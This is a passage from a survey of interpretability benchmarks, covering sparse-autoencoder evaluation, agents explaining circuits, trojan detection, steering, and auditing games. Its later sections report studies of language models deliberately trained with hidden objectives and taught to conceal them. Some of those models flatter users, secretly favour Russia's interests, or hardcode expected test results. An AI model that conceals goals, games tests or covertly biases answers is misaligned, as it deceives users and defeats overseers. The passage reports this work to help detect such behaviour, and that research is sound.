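4. Multiply each active direction by its strength, then add them all together with a constant vector.

Each vector has 34 active features on average. The SAE learns only from the finished vectors. It has just 4,096 latents, because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

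The benchmark's two quality measures compare the SAE with the true features. The earlier example with "Mary" and "Lily" shows how they work. The true features there were "female name" and "Lily", and the flawed dictionary B had one latent for female names except Lily and another for Lily alone. The table gives the cosine similarity of each latent with each feature, which is 0 for perpendicular directions:

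| | "Female name" (1, 0) | "Lily" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Latent (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The program pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The *matched cosine similarity* is the average over these pairs. Pairing the first latent with "female name" and the second with "Lily" gives a total of 1 + 0.71 = 1.71, while the other pairing gives 0.71, so the matched cosine similarity here is 1.71 / 2 ≈ 0.85.

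The second measure, *F1*, tests whether the latents are active at the right times. Suppose a text contains 100 female names and 40 of them are "Lily". The first latent responds to the other 60 and to nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is

2 × 1 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75.

The second latent responds to "Lily" every time and to nothing else, so its F1 is 1 and the average is 0.875. This dictionary reconstructs every vector perfectly and has a lower L0 than the correct one, but both measures detect its fault.

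The best F1 of any SAE in SynthSAEBench was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information for a higher score. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one after another, reconstructed the vectors best but did poorly on both quality measures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the vectors even better but recovered the features less well. They conclude that matching pursuit was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions.

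### Comparing the scores with known quality

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five architectures on the synthetic data and built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR from the known features. He couldn't do the same for automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real text. Some probing tasks tested whether a particular feature was active, while others combined two or three features, much as the concept "letter L" could cover separate features for the capital and lowercase letter.

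The table shows how well each score's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their ranking by matched cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sparse probing figures come from tasks that combine common features with rare ones.

| Score and number of latents | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
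| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores followed the true quality of SAEs fairly well but distinguished SAEs poorly near the top of the range. On tasks about a single common feature, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 99% with 16 latents, although their matched similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents removed, but Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The fixed number of removals could explain this too. The perfect SAE stores the unwanted concept in one or two latents, so removing 10 also deletes at least eight unrelated ones. With 500 removals, better SAEs tended to score lower.

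The evidence on TPP is mixed. With 10 latents, the score had no relation to matched similarity. With 500, the relation was moderate, but at that setting the score fell as real SAEs trained and had a correlation of −0.49 with F1. As a control, Chanin included rare features that the SAEs had probably not learned. TPP should have shown no relation to quality on these features, but it tracked quality more closely on them than on other features. He recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR.

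### Shuffled and random dictionaries

Chanin also damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2 in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the latents' directions, so each latent was active at the usual times but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he used random weights and kept the number of active latents the same.

| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
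|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling didn't affect sae-probes scores either. These probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, so they can't show that every direction is wrong. SCR, one of the two scores Chanin rejects, does show this. It is therefore useful for distinguishing a working SAE from a broken one, even though it is unreliable for ranking working SAEs.

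Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the scores with SAEs that could learn only in part. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the directions. They trained three restricted versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
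- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2, averaged over three runs. Explained variance measures how closely an SAE reconstructs its input and is 1 for a perfect copy.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
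| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' paper matches the fully trained SAE on every score, so their claim that the baselines match it is too strong. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each score. In their significance tests, which cover two language models and several architectures, the trained SAEs were better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The gaps are often small, though. On sparse probing, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.03, which is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for comparing single runs.

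The frozen decoder's good probing score is less surprising after Chanin's shuffling test, because probing doesn't use the decoder and this baseline's encoder is trained freely. Freezing a random encoder is a harder test, and it produced a larger gap from the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, while the fully trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

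The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a learned direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a strong resemblance to a real feature. With a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a learned component of about 0.31, the RAVEL score was still 0.68, so evidently even quite inaccurate directions can score well on RAVEL.

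One objection is that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of latents, so tests of single latents would miss what they learn. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the best baselines also came within 3% to 8% of trained SAEs when a probe could use five latents. But for the BatchTopK SAEs in the table, the trained version's lead grew from 4% with one latent to 6% with five, which gives the objection a little support. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

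### Another seed, another dictionary

Good scores also don't guarantee that a second SAE would contain the same latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on a small Pythia model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched the two sets of latents one to one, much as SynthSAEBench matches latents with true features, but separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

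By this definition the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

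Overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller SAEs with the original ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK ones. Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

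This instability is a serious problem for anyone who hopes one SAE will list all of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose think an SAE's latents are better seen as one useful way of dividing up the model's activations. The instability is weaker evidence that the latents are wrong, because if a model has many more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs can each find real features but share few of them.

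Song and colleagues have argued that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and they proposed a score for it. Such a score would be a useful addition to SAEBench, but it couldn't replace the existing scores, because a method that returned the same wrong directions on every run would get a perfect score.

### How far the audit's results apply

Chanin measured the noise using SAEs for three families of language models but followed training on only one model, Gemma-2. The comparison with known quality depends mainly on one synthetic dataset. When he changed how often the synthetic features were active and how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. He had only five trained SAEs per variation, so the exact values are uncertain.

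The synthetic data may also differ from real activations in ways that matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a linear direction, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features there should be or how much they should overlap. They argue that the benchmark is realistic partly because it reproduces patterns from SAEBench, such as Matryoshka's good results despite its poor reconstruction, so using it to judge SAEBench is somewhat circular.

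Different SAEs do best on other synthetic datasets. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 independent features. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features and Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs only 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. On Gemma-2, the TopK SAEs had no comparable advantage over their frozen versions.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained SAEs either on a simulated network's output scores or on the same information without the scaling that the output layer applies. Changing only how they generated the data reversed which input worked better. Removing the scaling raised the average similarity to the true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when they generated the features before the scaling, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they generated the features after it. A ranking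 from synthetic data may therefore depend on assumptions that nobody can check against a language model.

The case against TPP and SCR is still strong, because they also failed on real SAEs. Their failure weakens two of the five results that favoured Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench, as well as the finding that larger dictionaries make SCR scores worse. Matryoshka's lead on sparse probing and RAVEL is better supported, and Matryoshka SAEs also rank first in SynthSAEBench on both measures of known quality.

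Chanin suggests using more datasets, training the probes more reliably and no longer choosing latents at random. Korznikov and colleagues want every new architecture to beat their frozen baselines by a clear margin. Researchers could also report sae-probes and RAVEL together, since sae-probes tests when latents are active and RAVEL tests what their directions do. For now this works only for Gemma-2, because SAEBench's version of RAVEL has no prompts for other models.

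## Scoring written explanations and practical usefulness

Most of the tests described so far score lists of edges, directions or latents. But researchers usually want to describe in words what each part of a network does, and many also want to use that knowledge, for example to find a fault. Some benchmarks therefore score written explanations, and others score what people or AI agents can do with a method.

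### Describing a hidden function

To score a description, researchers need to know the right answer. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, wrote over 2,000 functions and had language models work out what each one does without seeing its definition. There are three main kinds:

- *Numeric functions*, such as a straight line or a wave. Some have random noise or wrong values in one interval.
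- *String functions*, such as reversing a word and then replacing one of its letters.
- *Word functions*, which imitate parts of a language model. Some respond to a concept, as a neuron might. Others return facts, such as a country's capital, and may fail for one continent.

The language model works as an agent. It chooses inputs, runs the function and uses the results to decide what to try next. In one run, GPT-4 had to identify a function that responds to road transport. It began with random words. "Car" scored 0.98, while "cat", "tree" and "house" scored almost 0. It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13, while "airplane" and "boat" scored almost 0. GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transport, although the low score for "train" suggested the narrower answer of road transport.

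For numeric functions, the agent also writes a program *g* that should imitate the hidden function *f*. The program counts as correct if

average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / average of *f*(*x*)² < 0.1, for *x* from −128 to 128.

A second language model reads each written description and chooses which of three examples fits it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

GPT-4, the best of the four models tested in 2023, succeeded on 33% of numeric functions. Its programs succeeded on 23% of string functions and its descriptions on 82%. Schwettmann and colleagues explain that the test for descriptions is more forgiving, because a vague or slightly wrong description can be enough to pick the right example. GPT-4 scored 56% on concepts when it chose all its own inputs and 89% when it started from a list that included two relevant words. When it chose its own inputs, it tended to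 try words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times*.

The numeric test can also be too loose. One function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around *x* = 5.7. GPT-4 measured 8.05 at *x* = 5 and 1.23 at *x* = 7, but its final program put the drop between −6 and 0. Because the program is right almost everywhere else, its error is about 0.04, well within the limit.

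FIND also tests only descriptions of behaviour. The agent sees inputs and outputs but never the inside of a network, and two different mechanisms can compute the same function.

### Explaining the parts of a planted circuit

A benchmark from June 2026 does require agents to look inside the network. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 InterpBench networks, whose planted circuits have 163 components in total. The agent receives a list of the circuit's components and five input-output examples. It must then assign each component one of five roles, describe in words what the component does, and say what task the whole circuit performs. In the network that computes the share of "x" tokens, for example, the MLP layer that marks each "x" is an "indicator", and the head that averages the marks is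 an "aggregator".

The researchers built an agent called HyVE, which studies one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute it. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE tries another, up to a total of three hypotheses. The table shows its results with four language models.

| Model | Roles correct | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks correct | Code that ran without errors |
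|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models scored the descriptions and tasks, and the lower score counted. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample of ten tasks.

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent could get 44% of the roles right by giving that answer every time. Qwen assigned two thirds of the roles correctly, but most of its descriptions were poor.

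An agent can also identify a network's task without understanding its circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which identified 77% of the tasks, matching HyVE with the same language model. But Claude Code intervened on only 15 of the 31 networks. It relied on observation alone for 12, and for the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Removing the intervention step from HyVE lowered its task score by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, so interventions help, but an agent can get most of the task score without them.

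The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3 8B uses to add three numbers. They derived reference explanations for its ten components from their own interventions. Claude explained eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini only one, although Gemini had written the best explanations of the planted circuits. Gemini often mistook a signal correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but the result is another reason not to assume that success on planted circuits carries over to learned ones.

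### Remembering the published answer

Khan and colleagues left out the indirect object task because a language model might have memorized the published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that such memorization does happen. In that study, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explained the components of six published circuits, and GPT-5 compared its explanations with those in the original papers. The agent did fairly well, but Claude did about as well when it was given a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single response, without choosing any experiments.

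The researchers then asked Claude about the indirect object circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed heads and their functions, including the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because its analysis never mentioned that it recognized the task and rarely used the original paper's terms.

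To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at every α. The tested agent's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so it was using the evidence. Accuracy hardly changed at lower values, and the experiment can't show whether the agent's memory of the paper made up for the noise or the real pattern was still visible through it.

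Another problem with scoring agents on agreement with a published paper is that the paper may be wrong. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this would lose marks for contradicting the published description.

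They therefore propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measure this change for every pair of heads, then check whether the heads an agent grouped together are more interchangeable with each other than with heads in other groups. The score ranges from −1 to 1. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups 0.03 on average and random groups −0.28. But the score tests only the grouping, so it would not detect an agent that put all the name movers together but described their function incorrectly.

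### Finding planted trojans

Other benchmarks avoid comparing explanations and test whether a method helps someone do a job. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes the network give a wrong answer when it sees a certain trigger. They used three kinds of trigger:

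- *Patches*: an image with a smiley emoji pasted into it becomes a "bullfrog".
- *Styles*: an image redrawn with the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- *Natural features*: a photograph that happens to contain a fork becomes a "cicada".

They first tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to beat a plain edge detector at marking the patch, much as one would expect from the 2018 sanity checks.

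Feature synthesis is harder because it has to reveal the trigger without using any images that contain it. These methods generate pictures that push the network strongly towards a class such as "cicada", and they work if the pictures show the trigger, such as a fork. For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at its pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. None of the methods reliably helped people find style triggers. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

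*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on this benchmark. Entrants tried to beat the 49% and to name the secret triggers of four more trojans. A team led by Yun set a new record and identified all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Angus Nicolson also identified all four. Of the other three entrants, two found three triggers and one found only the spoon.

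Both entries that found all four compared the faulty network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, for instance, looks for concepts that affect the faulty network's answer but not the clean network's. However, someone looking for an unknown fault often has no clean version of the network to use for comparison. The benchmark's developers add that planted trojans are probably easier to find than natural faults, because training links the trigger so strongly to the wrong answer.

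### Steering a model's answers

A method could also be useful for controlling a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a language model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They took 500 concepts for each test from the descriptions of GemmaScope's SAE latents. The model receives an ordinary instruction while the researchers steer it, for example by adding a vector for the concept to its activations. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*l*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

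score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*l*).

A fluent answer that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence still gets 0 if it is incoherent.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Among methods that work on activations, only one that Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper came close. SAEs did worse than simply taking the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, both in this test and in a second one on detecting whether a text contains the concept.

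The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because the other activation methods learn from examples labelled for the concept. For SAEs, the researchers pick a latent by its automatically written description, which may be wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled latents by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose the steering strength separately for each latent. With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting.

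This is good evidence that some SAE latents can steer a model as their labels suggest. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches among latents that seemed likely to affect the output, so their result doesn't show that an SAE will have a working latent for every concept a user needs. They also suggest that comparing steering with prompting is unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Someone who only wants the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can ignore this objection, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a latent represents the bridge, because a prompt's success isn't evidence about the latent.

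### Plain probes and DeepMind's decision

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested whether SAEs help with detection by comparing probes that read a few SAE latents with ordinary probes that read the model's activations directly. The researchers deliberately included conditions in which SAEs might help, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but ordinary probes did better overall, and adding SAE probes to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

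In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give basic research on SAEs lower priority. The team had been trying to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Plain probes did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of message that were not in the training data, where probes that used a few SAE latents did clearly worse. The team still expected to use SAEs as one tool among others.

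The decision was more convincing because the same team had built GemmaScope and so had reason to want SAEs to succeed. However, the team's study is not fully independent of the other probing study, because Neel Nanda, who leads the team, co-wrote both. Like the variable tests in MIB, the probing results provide little evidence about whether SAEs can help people notice something they weren't looking for.

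### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditing game tests this. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then trained the model to hide these beliefs.

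Three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, those three used SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches through its training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model, without access to its weights or training data. The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective with enough access, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. It is also hard to repeat, since the participants now know the answer.

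In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Some versions flatter users, others secretly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They planted each behaviour by training on either sample conversations or invented documents describing it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

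The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and usually gets one extra tool. It investigates and then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if at least one is right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, many prompts | 53.2% |
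| Fixing the first words of the answer, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools rely on prompting rather than examining the model's internals. They have the model continue a plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer someone else began, and a second language model supplies a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

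Tools that use the model's activations helped only on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and with the weaker protection against confessing. They raised the average success rate there from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger protection, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average. SAEs helped little on any group as a whole, though they helped in some individual cases. In one group, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, but two of the prompting tools raised this to 15 of 16.

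These figures depend on the agent as well as the tool. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE showed latents about the format of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as agents improve. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the tools might rank differently with a stronger one.

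The planted behaviours also need checking, because a tool can't fairly be faulted for missing a behaviour that a model hardly shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. AuditBench's main results come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

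### Does a useful method give a true explanation?

In December 2025, members of the DeepMind team argued that interpretability researchers should judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for goals nobody can measure yet. For example, researchers can't yet test whether a method would expose a future model that hides its aims, but they can test whether it exposes a planted behaviour. Their main argument is that people easily convince themselves of a plausible explanation. A task with a clear result shows whether the explanation adds anything beyond what simple methods achieve. The results for steering and probing support this, because SAEs had seemed promising for both until researchers compared them with prompts and plain probes.

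One reply is that usefulness on one task doesn't show that an explanation is true. Text completion found more than 80% of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, probably because it prompts them to produce text like their training documents. This helps an auditor but doesn't explain how the model produces the behaviour. Similarly, a vector can steer a model towards a concept even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent it. A tool can also produce convincing evidence for something false. Steering AuditBench models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

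Failure on a task also doesn't show that an explanation is false. The agent failed because it didn't follow up on the SAE latents about programming contests, which were relevant to the hidden behaviour.

Supporters of proxy tasks can answer that a task may require a correct explanation. Researchers could wait until an agent has written its explanation, then choose a head and ask the agent to predict what will happen when they swap that head's output. A good prompt or a remembered paper would not help much with that. A false explanation could still lead to a few correct predictions, but it would be unlikely to lead to correct ones over many trials.

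## Who used the benchmarks, and whether they narrowed the questions

DARPA's common tasks helped newcomers enter speech recognition. MIB gives interpretability researchers a similar start, with data, code and baseline methods to improve on. The 2025 shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop gave some indication of how many people would use it.

### Turnout for the shared task

The organizers published the call for entries, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), on 14 May and set a deadline of 1 August for results, about eleven weeks later. The fairly lenient rules let teams choose either track and leave out part of the benchmark, provided they covered at least two models. Teams could submit to the leaderboard twice a week, so they got some feedback from the private test set but could not easily tune a method to it by trial and error.

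Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods, and one team entered the variable track with two. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that this is a relatively small number. The workshop as a whole, BlackboxNLP (2025), specialises in analysing language models. It received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and 3 shared-task papers, so nearly everyone who submitted work had worked on something other than the shared task.

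Turnout may have been low for practical reasons, rather than because researchers thought MIB was a bad test. Eleven weeks is a short time to develop a method, write it up and run it on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and some teams may not have had the graphics cards. But these obstacles affect newcomers most, and a common task is supposed to help newcomers.

### New to the benchmark or new to the field

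MIB has 23 authors, two of them independent researchers and the rest from ten institutions. Twelve were at the Technion in Israel or Northeastern University in Boston. Comparing the 23 with the people who wrote the four entries shows how far the contest reached beyond those who built the benchmark.

| Entry | Track | Authors | Also MIB authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | circuits | 7 | 4 |
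| Mondorf and colleagues | circuits | 9 | 0 |
| Brunello and colleagues | circuits | 4 | 0 |
| Hirlimann, Liu and colleagues | variables | 9 | 0 |

The entries had 21 different authors, 17 of whom had not worked on MIB. The contest was narrower than these numbers suggest, because eight people co-wrote both the Mondorf and the Hirlimann papers. The four teams were therefore three groups, two of which had no MIB author.

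Those two groups were new to MIB, but not necessarily to interpretability. Hinrich Schütze and Barbara Plank, who co-wrote both of the overlapping papers, are established professors of language processing in Munich. Some of their co-authors may have been writing their first interpretability paper. To find out, someone would have to look up what each of the 17 had published before, or ask them why they entered.

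MIB's developers also did much of the work of running the contest. Four of the eight people who wrote the contest's final report are MIB authors. So are three of the seven editors of *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). A good part of the activity around MIB in 2025 therefore came from its own developers.

MIB's organizers thank several funders for supporting their research, including the European Research Council, the Dutch Research Council, the Azrieli Foundation, Google and Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of AI safety work. Some of this money came as personal fellowships. DARPA had much more influence over speech researchers, because it ran a research programme and set the test for the groups in it. Entering MIB's contest was voluntary, and research groups lost nothing by ignoring it.

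### Use outside the contest

Researchers have mostly used InterpBench and SAEBench without entering a leaderboard. MIB includes an InterpBench network, but this isn't independent adoption, because Rohan Gupta and Iván Arcuschin, two of InterpBench's four authors, are also MIB authors. Khan and colleagues used 84 InterpBench networks to test whether AI agents can explain circuits.

Three projects that used SAEBench's scores were mainly about whether such scores can be trusted. Gulko and colleagues compared their own benchmark with SAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues used it to test partly random autoencoders, and Chanin, one of its developers, audited it. These projects show that specialists take SAEBench seriously enough to test it, but not that it brought anyone into the field.

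These examples give only a minimum for how many people use the benchmarks. Citation counts would be higher but hard to interpret, because many researchers cite a benchmark without running it. A better measure would be the number of new methods whose inventors scored them on MIB, InterpBench or SAEBench.

A training programme helped to produce InterpBench, the benchmark by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues. Gupta and Thomas Kwa, who both worked on it, were fellows of MATS, which trains people for research in AI safety. Programmes like this may also have brought people into interpretability since 2023. Other possible reasons are that companies have released more open models to study, free software such as TransformerLens has made experiments easier, and coding agents can now write much of the code. Even if the number of interpretability researchers had doubled, crediting the benchmarks would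 require evidence that people joined because of them.

### The tasks people chose

The opposite worry is that benchmarks are too influential and lead researchers to study whatever has a score. Mueller and colleagues propose MIB as a stable standard for comparing methods. They also recognize that building a benchmark means judging what matters, and warn against hill-climbing, in which researchers raise a score step by step without learning anything that applies elsewhere. To counter this, they included the two little-studied kinds of multiple-choice question.

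The remedy had only a modest effect on what people entered. MIB scores circuits on 11 combinations of task and model. The team that included MIB authors entered nine, and the other two teams entered three each, for a total of 15 results in the published CMD scores. Eight of the 15 are for the indirect-object task, which makes up only four of the 11 combinations. All three teams tried it in GPT-2 small and Qwen, the two smallest models. Only one team entered science questions, and it entered only the easy ones, in Gemma. None of the entries has a published score on the planted circuit, the only network in MIB with a known answer.

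The team in the variable track worked on the tasks about city facts, simple multiple choice and carrying in arithmetic, but submitted nothing for the tasks on indirect objects or science. The choice of tasks was therefore less predictable in this track.

Computing requirements probably explain some of this pattern. The science questions require a model with at least 2 billion parameters, while a researcher can study the indirect object task in GPT-2 small on modest hardware. If so, adding neglected tasks to a benchmark won't be enough to get people to study them. The organizers could have lent entrants computing time or required every team to include at least one of the less popular tasks, though that requirement might have reduced the number of teams.

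Researchers already favored the indirect object identification task before MIB, and Sharkey and colleagues had given this preference as an example of streetlight interpretability. The task is also common in later studies unrelated to the MIB leaderboard, such as those by Sutter and colleagues and by Méloux and colleagues. Researchers like it because they can compare their results with earlier ones. MIB may have prolonged the preference a little by including the task for all four language models.

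GPT-2 small and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 recur across these benchmarks, but most researchers would probably choose small models anyway because larger ones take so much computing time. A benchmark can also encourage work on larger models, as AuditBench does with its 70-billion-parameter models.

### What an entrant can submit

A benchmark can also narrow research by limiting the form of the answers it accepts. Mueller and colleagues divide most interpretability methods into localization and featurization, and give each a track. Researchers submit a list of importance scores or a set of nine circuits for the circuit track, and a featurizer with the positions where it applies for the variable track. They cannot submit an explanation of how the model does the task to either track.

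Two researchers who submit the same edges for the indirect object task get the same CMD, even if they disagree about whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the giver's name or position. The variable track can test these two ideas against each other, but only because someone has already written both down as causal models.

A more serious restriction is that the organizers of BlackboxNLP's variable track have to name a variable before anyone can look for it. BlackboxNLP describes the track as finding "specific known causal variables". If Llama adds numbers without using a carry variable, a researcher who discovered what it does instead could not submit that finding to the track.

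Four of MIB's developers, Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and Belinkov, have studied this question. Their 2025 paper *Arithmetic without Algorithms*, which Arad and colleagues cite, argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb. Building a benchmark that tests for a carry evidently didn't stop these researchers from asking whether a carry is the right thing to look for. But their result is hard to turn into a leaderboard entry, and a student who wants a clear measure of success might choose a different project.

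Entrants in the variable track can write their own featurizer in Python, so they don't have to accept attention heads, neurons or SAE latents as the units of a network. This partly answers the objection that early contests would lock the field into one way of dividing a network. The circuit track is less flexible because it scores only the model's standard components, their neurons and the connections between them.

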